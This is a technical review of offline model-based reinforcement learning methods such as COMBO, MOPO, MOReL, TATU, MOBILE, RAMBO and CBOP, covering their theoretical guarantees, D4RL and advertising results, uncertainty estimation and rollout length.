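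COMBO's guarantee is weaker than CQL's, which holds at every recorded state, apart from sampling error. COMBO's adjustment averages to zero over the training mixture, so it lowers values on the rollouts and raises them on the recorded data by the same total amount. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that COMBO overestimates the values of at least some recorded state-action pairs, but they consider this an advantage because it makes the method less pessimistic.

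Yu and colleagues also concede that the required β may be quite large. With γ = 0.99, f = 0.5 and R_max = 1, if the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the model-error term is at most 0.99 per step, which the penalty of 2β on an unlogged pair can cover. For a deterministic robot, any prediction error makes δ = 1, which raises that bound to 99. Even β = 5, the largest value they tried, gives a penalty of only 10, so COMBO's success on such robots can't be due to meeting the theorem's conditions.

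### When COMBO is less pessimistic than CQL

Yu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for COMBO's values to be higher than CQL's, on average, over logged states and the new policy's actions:

E_ρ[π(a | s)/π_β(a | s)] ≤ E_{d, π}[π(a | s)/π_β(a | s)]

The ratio measures how far the new policy departs from the recorded behaviour. The left-hand side averages it over states visited in rollouts, and the right-hand side averages it over logged states. Suppose the log visits two states equally often. In the first, the policies are those of the two-action example and the average ratio is 2.78. In the second, the policies agree and the ratio is 1, so the right-hand side is 1.89. If rollouts visit the first state 20% of the time, the left-hand side is 1.36 and COMBO is less pessimistic. If they visit it 80% of the time, the left-hand side is 2.42 and the condition fails.

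According to Yu and colleagues, the condition is likely to hold because rollouts mostly reach unfamiliar states. But the comparison covers only logged states and leaves out any penalty on other states. COMBO can therefore satisfy the condition by being very pessimistic about states that CQL never evaluates. The derivation also assumes f = 1, so no generated transition enters the Bellman error. Yu and colleagues say a similar condition exists for other values of f but is hard to interpret.

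### The guarantee of safe improvement

A second guarantee concerns the final policy rather than its estimated value. With high probability, its true return is at least that of the behaviour policy minus ζ, where, leaving out constants,

ζ = γf/(1 − γ)² · (sampling error) + γ(1 − f)/(1 − γ)² · δ − βC/(1 − γ)

The sampling error is larger when the log contains few examples of the states the policy visits, and when the policy departs further from recorded behaviour. This error term is proportional to f, and the term for the model's bias δ is proportional to 1 − f. The last term is the gain from the penalty, where C is a lower bound on how much larger ν is for the new policy than for the behaviour policy. If the gain exceeds the two error terms combined, ζ is negative and the new policy is guaranteed to improve on the behaviour policy.

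It therefore makes sense to rely on the model when data is scarce and the model is accurate, and on the log when the dynamics are hard to learn. But the model is trained on the same log, so scarce data usually raises both sampling error and model error.

A larger β does not always help, because C in the formula depends on the policy that training produces. That policy maximises its return in the mixture minus the penalty, so βC/(1 − γ) can never exceed the improvement predicted in the mixture. A very large β pushes the policy towards the log until C disappears.

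More basically, the proof assumes that every backup gives real outcomes weight f and model outcomes weight 1 − f, but in an actual mixed batch the weights also depend on how often each state-action pair appears in each source. At f = 0.5, real outcomes have a weight of 0.1 for the pair with densities 0.01 and 0.09, and zero for an unlogged pair. The factor 1 − f therefore understates the effect of model bias wherever the policy goes outside the logged data.

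### Tasks that differ from the logged behaviour

The clearest evidence for COMBO comes from three tasks whose goal differs from that of the agents that collected the data. For halfcheetah-jump, SAC trained a robot to run, and Yu and colleagues relabelled the rewards of all its transitions to favour jumping as high as possible. For ant-angle, they did the same with a four-legged robot, relabelling the rewards to favour running at an angle of 30 degrees. For sawyer-door-close, a robot arm had to close a door, but the 50,000 transitions came from policies trained to open it. Half of these transitions came from a fully trained policy and half from one that performed about half as well.

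They compared COMBO with CQL, with MOPO, which subtracts an estimate of the model's uncertainty from generated rewards, and with MOReL, which uses such an estimate to keep the policy away from unknown states. In a separate experiment they ran CQL on MBPO's mixed batches. That combination penalises unseen actions only at logged states, so comparing it with COMBO isolates the effect of penalising the generated states. The table shows average returns, or success rates for the door:

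| Task | Log, average | Log, best | CQL | CQL + MBPO | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump | −1,022.6 | 1,808.6 | 741.1 | 4,053.4 | 4,016.6 | 3,228.7 | 5,308.7 |
| ant-angle | 866.7 | 2,311.9 | 2,473.4 | 809.2 | 2,530.9 | 2,660.3 | 2,776.9 |
| sawyer-door-close | 5% | 100% | 36.7% | 62.7% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 98.3% |

On the jumping task, CQL did worse than the best logged episode, while COMBO's return was almost three times that episode's. Most of COMBO's gain over CQL comes from the generated data, since CQL with MBPO already reached 4,053.4. Changing where the penalty applies added roughly another 1,300. On ant-angle, by contrast, adding rollouts to CQL without penalising the generated states cut its return by two-thirds, to below the log's average. COMBO, which does penalise those states, recovered that loss, but its return was only 12% higher than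 CQL's.

COMBO's 95% confidence intervals were ±575.5, ±43.6 and ±3.0 percentage points, so its lead on the jumping and door tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Its scores in the separate experiment with CQL and MBPO were slightly different (5,392.7, 2,764.8 and 100%), but the ranking was the same.

Yu and colleagues suspected that MOPO and MOReL fell behind because their uncertainty estimates were poor. To check, they compared MOPO's uncertainty measure, the largest variance predicted by any network in the ensemble, with the model's true error on the jumping and ant tasks. They scaled both quantities to between 0 and 1 and fitted a straight line. The uncertainty did not predict the error accurately.

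This supports their reason for avoiding uncertainty estimates, but it doesn't show that bad estimates caused the lower scores. Predicted variance mainly describes noise, and disagreement between the networks might have worked better. MOPO also reached 91% of COMBO's return on ant-angle, one of the two tasks where its uncertainty measure failed. A penalty based on a poor estimate may still help if it makes the learner generally cautious about generated data.

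### Image tasks and D4RL

For tasks with camera images, Yu and colleagues trained a model that compresses each image into a short vector and predicts how the vector changes. COMBO then ran on those vectors. On four datasets for a simulated walker, its average score was 66.1, compared with 65.4 for LOMPO, an earlier method that uses uncertainty estimates on compressed images. On a door-opening task with mixed data, COMBO and LOMPO both succeeded every time. With expert data alone, COMBO opened the door in 96.7% of attempts, and every other method failed completely. Expert data is narrow, so one would expect a learned model to be least useful there.

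On D4RL's walking robots, the 2021 scores add up as follows, with three robots for each type of data:

| Data | CQL | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 53.2 | 60.7 | 116.5 | 63.7 |
| medium | 205.5 | 88.1 | 215.3 | 233.3 |
| medium-replay | 127.4 | 159.6 | 183.6 | 200.6 |
| medium-expert | 272.1 | 131.6 | 257.6 | 304.4 |
| All 12 datasets | 658.2 | 440.0 | 773.0 | 802.0 |

Yu and colleagues count COMBO as the best method on nine of the 12 datasets. By their own figures it is eight, because behavioural cloning scored 111.9 on the hopper's medium-expert data and COMBO scored 111.1. COMBO's lead over CQL was largest on the medium-replay data, where it totalled 73 points. This data comes from many different policies and should give an accurate model. However, 41 of the 73 points come from the hopper. CQL's newer score there, in Kim and Oh's comparison, is 88.7, close to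 COMBO's 89.5 from 2021, so it is unclear how much of the original lead would remain.

COMBO is difficult to rerun for new comparisons because its code was not released. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) therefore copies COMBO's published scores and compares them with other methods' results on a newer version of D4RL. In *COSBO*, which replaces COMBO's learned model with an imperfect simulator, Kargar and Kyrki (2024) used an unofficial implementation of COMBO and found that its performance varied with the random seed, initial weights and settings.

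### Penalising inaccurate rollouts more: DOMAIN

COMBO lowers the value of an accurate generated transition as much as that of an inaccurate one. *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (2023) points out that values spread through the unseen states that rollouts find, but COMBO penalizes all of those states in proportion to β. The penalty therefore removes some of the benefit of the states that the model was built to reach.

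Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DOMAIN*, replace ρ with a distribution ω that puts more weight on generated pairs whose predicted outcomes look wrong. They train two classifiers to distinguish real transitions from generated ones. One sees the state, the action and the next state, while the other sees only the state and the action. By Bayes' theorem, the odds from the first divided by the odds from the second estimate the ratio

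P̂(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a)

where P̂ is the model's probability for the next state and P is the true one. Suppose the first classifier gives a transition an 80% chance of being generated, or odds of 4 to 1. If the second gives the state and action alone a 50% chance, the ratio is 4, and the predicted outcome is suspicious. If the second also gives 80%, the ratio is 1. The pair is then typical of rollouts, but its outcome looks normal.

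DOMAIN averages this ratio over several predicted next states and scales the results so that the weights ω sum to 1. The tabular adjustment becomes λ(ω − d)/d_f, where λ replaces β and f is still the real share. The value of a pair that appears only in rollouts falls by λω/((1 − f)·d_model). If the pair's weight is half its density in the rollouts, its value falls half as much as in COMBO. The value of an accurate pair can rise if the pair is common in the log.

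On nine D4RL datasets, DOMAIN averaged 89.2 over five seeds, compared with 82.0 for COMBO's published scores. Nearly all of the lead came from the medium-replay data, where DOMAIN gained a total of 60 points across three robots. On the hopper's medium data, however, DOMAIN scored 70.3 and COMBO 97.2. Liu and colleagues explain that medium data is narrow, so the model's rollouts are narrow too, and the classifiers can hardly distinguish them from the logged data. The classifiers also have no real outcomes to compare with when a state-action pair is missing from the log, so their ratio is an extrapolation, like the model's prediction.

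The comparison also favours DOMAIN because Liu and colleagues chose its settings using scores in the true environment, while COMBO's rule used only the log. They ran four combinations of λ and rollout length on each dataset and kept the one with the highest score. The settings had a large effect on the scores, which ranged from −0.1 to 81.5 on walker2d's medium data. The classifiers add about 5% to COMBO's training time.

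### COMBO's penalty in an advertising system

The best test outside simulation comes from ByteDance. In *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies that set how much to pay app users for watching an advertisement. The app has to promise the payment before the advertising revenue is known. The action is the amount offered, and the reward is the advertising revenue minus a weighted payment cost. An episode is a series of up to 6–20 offers and ends early if the user declines one.

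The dynamics model predicts whether the user accepts, whether the user watches to the end, how much revenue the view brings, and how the user's state changes. It generates one-step rollouts from logged states, and the share of real data falls from 1 to 0.5 during training. The critic trains on the mixture with a COMBO-style penalty. The actor maximises the critic's values, with an added imitation term, as in TD3+BC, that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones.

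The imitation term uses only real transitions, so it never trains the policy to imitate an action that appears only in rollouts. This avoids the problem that generated data causes for policy constraints. The penalty is also closer to CQL's than it looks, because it applies to new actions at the state where each generated transition starts, and with one-step rollouts that state always comes from the logged data.

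Zhao and colleagues ran the method with and without the penalty, and with and without generated data. A separate model, trained to predict users' responses, scored the policies on held-out users. The figures are predicted changes in net profit per user, averaged over three seeds, for critics based on TD3+BC and on IQL:

| Training data | Penalty | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | No | +14.1% | +15.9% |
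| Real only | Yes | +12.6% | +14.0% |
| Real and generated | No | −2.3% | +3.5% |
| Real and generated | Yes | +20.9% | +20.8% |

These differences are large compared with the standard deviations, which are about one percentage point. Generated data alone removed most or all of the profit gain, and the penalty alone slightly reduced it. Using both did better than every other combination. The imitation term did not protect the learner from the model's errors, presumably because it constrains the actor while the errors enter through the critic's targets.

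They also ran COMBO's original objective, without the imitation term, using the same dynamics model. Averaged over three sets of logs, it scored +21.5%, compared with +16.6% for CQL on real data. The versions with an imitation term scored +21.5% and +22.0%, so there is little sign that imitation adds anything when the penalty is already used.

The scoring model has much the same inputs and targets as the dynamics model, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the two may share errors. Tests on live users are more convincing. With more than ten million devices in each group, the IQL version with generated data and the penalty earned 7.96% more net profit per user than TD3+BC. When plain IQL later replaced this version, profit fell by 6.56%. Both differences had p-values below 0.0001, and spending on payments did not change significantly. An earlier test had found no significant difference between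 plain IQL and TD3+BC, so the switch to IQL probably did not cause the gain. The live tests did not include COMBO's original objective.

This problem is easier than controlling a robot because the action is a single number, episodes are short, and the company had randomly varied its payments by up to 50% or 70%, so the logs covered nearby actions well. On D4RL's halfcheetah, without further tuning, adding generated data and the penalty changed the scores of IQL and TD3+BC by between −1.5 and +2.0 points.

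COMBO and its descendants leave the generated transitions unchanged and correct the values that the critic learns from them. Other methods lower the transitions' rewards or discard them before the critic trains on them. The two approaches can be combined. For example, TATU cuts off unreliable rollouts before COMBO trains on them.

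## Penalising, truncating and filtering generated transitions

A dynamics model can estimate how reliable each of its predictions is. MOPO, MOReL and TATU use that estimate to alter or discard generated transitions before the critic trains on them. MOBILE instead lowers the critic's targets, and RAMBO makes the dynamics model pessimistic.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward: MOPO

MOPO follows the offline version of MBPO, but each generated transition enters D_model with a lower reward:

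r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error at (s, a), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Real transitions keep their recorded rewards.

The theory builds on the earlier lemma that traces the error in a policy's return to gaps between the expected values of predicted and real next states. If λu is at least γ times the gap everywhere, subtracting it removes any overestimate, and the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. Yu and colleagues then prove that the policy with the best penalised return earns, in the real environment, at least

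η(π) − 2λ · ε_u(π)

for every policy π. η(π) is π's real return, and ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's path in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate π by λε_u(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The learner can therefore leave the logged data whenever the gain exceeds the cost in uncertainty.

If u is the share of misplaced next-state probability, then in theory λ is γ · r_max/(1 − γ). For a hopper earning at most 3 per step at γ = 0.99, λ is 297. In practice nobody can compute this u, so MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and tunes λ as a hyperparameter. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees".

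Comparing MOPO with plain MBPO isolates the effect of the penalty. In the 2020 results, the penalty raised the score on 11 of 12 walking-robot datasets and raised the average from 23.5 to 36.7. It lowered the score on the hopper's medium-expert data from 56.0 to 23.7, though MBPO's standard deviation there was 34.5. The penalty mattered most on ant-angle, where the robot must run at 30 degrees to the logged direction. It raised the return on that task from 13.6 to 2,530.9.

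Unlike COMBO's adjustment, this penalty can be larger for inaccurate predictions than for accurate ones. In the earlier mixture example, the real target was 10 and the generated target was 14. If λu were 4, both targets would be 10 and the real share f would no longer affect the fitted value. If the ensemble failed to detect the error and u were zero, the fitted value at f = 0.5 would stay at 13.6.

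### Ending the rollout in a bad state: MOReL

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. The value of HALT is therefore −κ/(1 − γ), or −300 for κ = 3 and γ = 0.99. Known pairs keep their predicted next states and ordinary rewards.

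In the theory, a pair is known only if the model provably misplaces at most a share α of its next-state probability. The practical version measures the greatest distance between any two of the ensemble's predictions,

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

where f_i is the next state that network i predicts. The pair is unknown if disc exceeds a threshold, which the user has to tune. Agreement among four networks is not proof of accuracy, so the practical detector doesn't provide the guarantee that the theory needs.

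With that guarantee, a policy's return in the altered model can exceed its real return by at most 2γ · R_max · α/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the distribution of starting states. The result can still be too pessimistic. Even with a perfect model of the known pairs, the bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one includes

2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first meets an unknown pair. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, this is about 181 if T is 10, 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so a good policy that soon leaves the known region gets almost no protection from the bound.

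MOReL trains its policy entirely in the altered model, apart from an optional imitation step at the start, so its batches contain no real transitions. Kidambi and colleagues compared it with training in the same kind of model without HALT. The policy trained without HALT often matched the best model-free methods for a while, then deteriorated after a few hundred updates on hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d. MOReL improved steadily, and its return in the altered model never greatly exceeded its return in the real environment.

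### Adding up the uncertainty: TATU

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stop a rollout when its total uncertainty becomes too large. TATU, as they call the method, adds up u along the rollout and compares the total with

ε = (1/α) · max u(s, a) over the logged pairs

where u is MOPO's estimator and α is usually 2. An entire rollout must therefore have less total uncertainty than half the largest value in the log. Tying the threshold to the log lets it adapt to each dataset, but a single badly predicted logged transition can raise it for every rollout.

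TATU's formal version lowers each reward by λu and subtracts another κ at the step where the total crosses ε. But the published pseudocode discards that step, so no transition with the κ penalty reaches the buffer. Under the pseudocode, TATU omits the risky region from the generated data but doesn't train the critic to assign it low values.

Zhang and colleagues' performance bound for TATU grows with 1/(1 − γ), while MOReL's grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so they describe theirs as tighter. But theirs contains a term, (r_max + λu_max + κ)/(1 − γ), that does not shrink with more data. If rewards are never negative, no policy can fall short of the best one by more than r_max/(1 − γ), so the bound would hold for any policy and the evidence for TATU has to come from its experiments.

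### One rollout under three rules

As an example, a five-step rollout has a predicted reward of 3 at each step and uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2, with λ = 1. For simplicity, all three methods use these numbers, although MOReL measures uncertainty differently. MOReL's threshold is 0.5. The largest uncertainty in the log is 1, so with α = 2 TATU's threshold is also 0.5.

| Step | u | Running total | MOPO stores | MOReL's rule leaves | TATU stores |
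|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | reward 2.9 | reward 3 | reward 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | reward 2.7 | reward 3 | reward 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | reward 2.8 | reward 3 | nothing, rollout ends |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | reward 2.3 | reward 3, next state HALT | – |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | reward 2.8 | – | – |

MOPO keeps all five transitions. Keeping step 5 is risky because the model's estimated uncertainty there is low, yet the step starts from a state that the model may have predicted wrongly at step 4. A penalty computed one step at a time doesn't account for that earlier error. Yu and colleagues see a potential advantage in the soft penalty, since the policy can take a few risky actions and return to states the data covers without the rollout ending.

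MOReL's rule keeps step 4 but, with κ = 3, gives it a target of 3 − 0.99 × 300 = −294, so the policy learns to avoid that action. TATU stops the rollout earlier, at a step that is not very uncertain by itself, because it also counts the uncertainty of the first two steps.

### What truncation added on D4RL

Zhang and colleagues added TATU to five methods. For the model-free ones, an autoencoder fitted to the log chose the rollout actions, which keeps the generated actions close to recorded ones. The table gives average normalised scores over five seeds, with the datasets on which TATU lowered the score:

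| Base method | Datasets | Without TATU | With TATU | Where TATU did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 12 | 49.4 | 71.3 | halfcheetah random (35.9 to 33.3), medium (73.1 to 61.9), medium-replay (69.2 to 67.2) |
| COMBO | 12 | 66.8 | 72.0 | halfcheetah random (38.8 to 29.3), walker2d random (7.0 to 5.3), walker2d medium (81.9 to 77.4), hopper medium-expert (111.1 to 106.5) |
| CQL | 15 | 67.3 | 73.3 | halfcheetah medium (47.0 to 44.9), walker2d medium (73.3 to 65.7), halfcheetah expert (96.3 to 90.8), walker2d expert (108.5 to 108.3) |
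| BCQ | 15 | 64.5 | 69.0 | walker2d random (4.9 to 3.4), hopper expert (109.0 to 103.9) |
| TD3+BC | 15 | 67.5 | 72.9 | walker2d expert (110.2 to 110.0) |

About three-quarters of MOPO's gain comes from the hopper, where the medium-replay score rose from 32.7 to 104.4. CQL gained 52 of its 89 total points on the three random datasets. BCQ gained only 1 point there, presumably because its constraint ties the policy to the recorded actions, which are random in these datasets.

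Weak baselines may exaggerate these gains. On the nine non-random datasets, Zhang and colleagues' scores average 59.6 for MOPO alone and 86.7 with TATU, a gain of 27 points. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *OCEAN-MBRL* (2024), plain MOPO averaged 77.4 on the same datasets, after twice as many training steps. Against that baseline, the gain would be about 9 points.

The average gain from adding TATU to COMBO would disappear if the baseline were Wu and colleagues' own run of COMBO. That run used the same number of steps and averaged 89.8 on the nine datasets, slightly above the 88.7 of COMBO with TATU. Zhang and colleagues instead used COMBO scores identical to those published in 2021. The CQL and TD3+BC baselines also match those in Kim and Oh's 2026 comparison to the decimal, so both papers probably took them from the same runs.

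OCEAN, the method of Wu and colleagues, also truncates rollouts, but it checks each step separately against the largest uncertainty in the log. In the example above, that limit would be 1 and OCEAN would keep all five steps. It also adds noise to the rollout actions where the model is confident, to reach more varied states. OCEAN raised MOPO's average from 77.4 to 92.5 and COMBO's from 89.8 to 92.3. A well-trained COMBO therefore already had much of the benefit that truncation and filtering gave MOPO.

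TATU's best threshold depends on the learner. On the hopper's medium-replay data, MOPO scored 104.4 at α = 2 but only 52.8 at α = 5, where the threshold is so strict that it removes most rollouts, and with them most of MOPO's training data. TD3+BC did better with a stricter threshold, scoring 32.1 at α = 1 and 61.9 at α = 4. Plain TD3+BC scored 60.9, so the loose threshold did considerable harm, probably because the behaviour-cloning term imitates every action that passes the filter.

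Zhang and colleagues also compared TATU with CABI, which keeps only transitions on which a forward and a reverse model agree. With TD3+BC, TATU scored higher on five of six datasets, although they used their own implementation of CABI. The lead was large only on random data for hopper (31.6 against 15.7) and walker2d (21.4 against 6.0).

### Penalising disagreement about value: MOBILE

An error in the predicted next state matters only if it changes the value. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure disagreement after the critic has valued the predictions. Their method, MOBILE, computes a Bellman target with each network in the ensemble and subtracts the spread of these targets:

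y = r̂ + γQ(ŝ′, a′) − β · std over i of [r̂ + γQ(ŝ′ᵢ, a′ᵢ)]

where ŝ′ᵢ is network i's predicted next state, a′ᵢ is the policy's action there, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five networks predict next states that are far apart but have values of 59, 60, 60, 60 and 61. At γ = 0.99, the standard deviation of the targets is only 0.6, so MOBILE subtracts almost nothing at β = 1, whereas MOReL's rule might end the rollout. Now suppose the five predictions are close together, but three have the hopper upright, with a value of 60, and two have it starting to fall, with a value of 10. The standard deviation of the targets is now 24.2, but a measure of distance between states would barely detect the disagreement.

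MOPO can compute its penalised reward once and store it, whereas MOBILE's penalty changes with the critic. Errors in the critic therefore also affect MOBILE's penalty. If the critic gives the same inflated value to every unfamiliar state, the targets agree and the penalty vanishes.

Sun and colleagues report that their measure is much closer to the true Bellman error than earlier ones, and that MOBILE outperformed previous methods on most tasks in the offline benchmarks D4RL and NeoRL. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* notes that researchers have interpreted MOPO's penalty as a response to noise in the environment and MOBILE's as a response to missing data. An ensemble's total variance combines the effects of noise and missing data.

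### Training the model against the policy: RAMBO

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid estimating uncertainty. They look for the policy with the best return in the worst plausible model:

max over π of min over T̂ in M_D of V^π(T̂)

The set M_D contains the models whose squared total variation distance from the maximum-likelihood model, averaged over the logged data D, is at most ξ. This constraint does not restrict the models at state-action pairs outside D. The true environment belongs to M_D with high probability, and when it does, a policy's worst-case value over the set is a lower bound on its real value.

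RAMBO alternates between improving the policy and making the model worse for it. The second step moves the model's parameters φ against the gradient

E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) · ∇ log T̂_φ(s′, r | s, a)]

which lowers the probability of outcomes that are better than expected and raises that of worse ones. Suppose the model gives an unlogged action an even chance of leaving the hopper upright, with a value of 60, or stumbling, with a value of 10. The update shifts probability towards stumbling, and the rollouts then contain more stumbles. At a logged pair, the model must also keep predicting the recorded outcomes, which limits the shift.

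MOPO and MOReL penalise uncertain transitions, while RAMBO makes the predicted outcomes worse. RAMBO's limit on logged pairs applies only on average, so with ξ = 0.01 a model could be completely wrong on 1% of the logged data, possibly including a rare but important transition, and still count as plausible.

In Wu and colleagues' runs, RAMBO averaged 84.1 on the nine datasets, between MOPO at 77.4 and COMBO at 89.8. Its scores also varied widely, with standard deviations above 25 points on three datasets, so avoiding uncertainty estimates did not by itself make training more reliable.

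### Weighting model-based and model-free targets: CBOP

Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, use rollouts only to compute targets for logged transitions. Starting from a recorded (s, a, r, s′), their method, CBOP, follows the model for h further steps and then uses the critic:

R_h = r + γr̂₁ + … + γʰr̂_h + γʰ⁺¹Q(ŝ_{h+1}, a_{h+1})

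R₀ is the ordinary model-free target. Larger values of h rely more on the model and less on the critic. Using ensembles of both, CBOP estimates a mean μ_h and standard deviation σ_h for each target, weights each mean by 1/σ_h², and trains the critic towards

μ − ψσ, where σ² = 1/(Σ 1/σ_h²)

with μ the weighted mean and ψ the degree of pessimism.

For example, let R₀, R₁ and R₂ have means of 50, 46 and 44 and standard deviations of 10, 5 and 10. The weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so μ is 46.3 and σ is 4.1. With ψ = 2, the target is 38.2. If the critic improves and the standard deviation of R₀ falls to 2, R₀ gets 83% of the weight and the average horizon drops from 1 step to 0.2. Jeong and colleagues observed this shift when they trained CBOP on random hopper data. It relied heavily on the model at first and less as the critic improved. Without the pessimistic term, the target values diverged.

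CBOP weights the targets as if their errors were independent, but the targets share a critic and the early steps of the rollout. If three targets each had a standard deviation of 10 and identical errors, σ should be 10, but CBOP would compute 5.8. A larger ψ can compensate only roughly. CBOP also never trains the critic at generated states, which avoids some of the problems of mixed batches but loses the wider coverage that rollouts can offer.

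Jeong and colleagues report that CBOP achieves the best results on 11 of 18 D4RL datasets, with average gains of 116.4% over MOPO, 23.2% over MOReL and 23.7% over COMBO. The first two figures are consistent with a CBOP average of about 79 and MOPO's original average of 36.7. The gain over MOPO would be about 61% if measured against the average of 49.4 that Zhang and colleagues report for MOPO.

### Can an ensemble recognise its own errors?

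Every method here except RAMBO needs its uncertainty estimate to be higher where the model is wrong. Yu and colleagues' main argument for COMBO is that such estimates are unreliable, and they found that MOPO's uncertainty measure did not predict the true error accurately on two tasks. Networks with the same design trained on the same data can make the same extrapolation errors, which a penalty or filter based on their disagreement then misses.

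The most direct test replays model rollouts in the simulator and compares each predicted next state with the true one. Using this test, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that ensemble penalties generally tracked error best among the measures it tried. On halfcheetah, however, they tracked error much less closely on rollouts from policies trained in the model than on data from other policies. Policies trained in the model are the ones that exploit its errors. All three datasets on which TATU lowered MOPO's score are also halfcheetah datasets, which fits this finding but doesn't establish the cause.

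Two studies from late 2026 found the same weakness in models that predict learned image features:

- *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error. It was 0.678 for actions from a policy trained on the task and 0.027 for random actions.
- *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested predictions of a block's position. After 10 steps, unfamiliar actions had raised the error from 38 pixels to 99, a factor of 2.6, but disagreement only by a factor of 1.2. By step 50, disagreement was lower for the unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones. Simply counting the steps in a rollout ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

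The last finding is a particular problem for TATU, because a running total of uncertainty always grows with the number of steps. If disagreement adds little beyond the step count, a fixed rollout length would work about as well. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested this on a robotic world model, but found that disagreement still tracked error when the rollout and the number of steps were both held constant. Disagreement was therefore not merely reflecting rollout length or episode difficulty.

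These results are compatible if disagreement tracks model error near the data but not far from it. As the title of *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* indicates, an uncertainty estimate can also rank errors correctly but be wrong about their size. Correct ranking may be enough for a filter that keeps the least uncertain transitions, and tuning λ can correct estimates that are off by a constant factor. But MOPO's lower bound requires more than correct ranking, because λu must be at least as large as the error at every state-action pair.

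*The Intervention Gap* improved its ranking of errors by giving equal weight to the networks' disagreement and a score for how close an input is to the training data. This addresses the main failure, because the closeness score can flag an unfamiliar input even when the networks agree. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) got better D4RL results from one well-calibrated model than from ensembles. The model is autoregressive, so it predicts the next state one part at a time, with each part depending on those before it.

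The choice of estimator may also matter less than the objection implies. Zhang and colleagues found that MOPO's predicted variance and MOReL's disagreement performed similarly, though they measure different things. Some of the benefit may come simply from discouraging the learner from relying on generated data.

### Newer combinations

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) joins a penalty like MOBILE's to truncation like MOReL's. Its analysis uses the penalty

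Γ(s, a) = β · u(s, a) near the data, and V_max elsewhere

where V_max is the largest possible error in a Bellman target. The method doesn't rely on the uncertainty estimate far from the data, where the evidence for it is weakest, and ends the rollout there instead. It still has to draw the boundary correctly. MoReBRAC, the method in *Beyond Static Datasets*, likewise combines several filters with a reward penalty.

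Other recent work keeps the original penalty. *MOBODY* (2025), which learns partly from an environment with different dynamics, subtracts from the reward a multiple of the uncertainty of seven transition models and reports that this is sufficient. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the penalty to multiplayer games, using the largest difference between any two networks' predicted rewards.

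*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that penalising each transition separately overlooks how uncertainty about the dynamics affects long-term reward. *VIPO* (ICML 2026) instead tries to improve the model by adding a term for inconsistent value estimates to its training loss. The two papers address different settings, so their results don't show which approach is better.

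Two further experiments suggest that better handling of uncertainty doesn't always produce a better policy. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) used truncation while training a model of a four-legged robot. The model's predictions stayed coherent for 160 steps, whereas those of a model trained with a fixed 8-step horizon collapsed. Yet policies trained in the two models showed no clear difference. A stronger MOPO-style penalty narrowed the gap between reward in the model and reward in the simulator, but it also lowered reward in the model.

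*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* combined both remedies in online MBPO, keeping only the least uncertain one-step transitions and penalising their rewards. This did not fix a model that underestimated rewards, because filtering only selects from the model's predictions, and penalising rewards that are already too low increases the error.

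## How long generated trajectories should be

Rollout length determines how much a value estimate depends on the model and how much it depends on the critic. For a rollout of H steps, the estimate for the first state is the discounted sum of H predicted rewards plus γ^H times the critic's value for the last state. A longer rollout reduces the weight on the critic's value but lets more model error accumulate.

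If γ = 0.99 and the model misplaces 1% of the next-state probability at every step, then after h steps the discount on the final value estimate and the guaranteed overlap between the model's state distribution and the real one are both 0.99^h.

MOPO-style methods usually stop each rollout after one to five steps to limit model error. Sims and colleagues found that such short rollouts can ruin training even when the model makes no errors.

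### Values that training never corrects

Each transition updates the critic's value only at the state where the transition starts. A k-step rollout therefore never updates the value of its last state, s_k, even though that value affects the target for s_{k−1}.

Often this does no harm, because another rollout reaches the same state at an earlier step and training updates the state's value there. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it sooner. Training uses the value of such a state as a target but never corrects it, however many rollouts the model generates.

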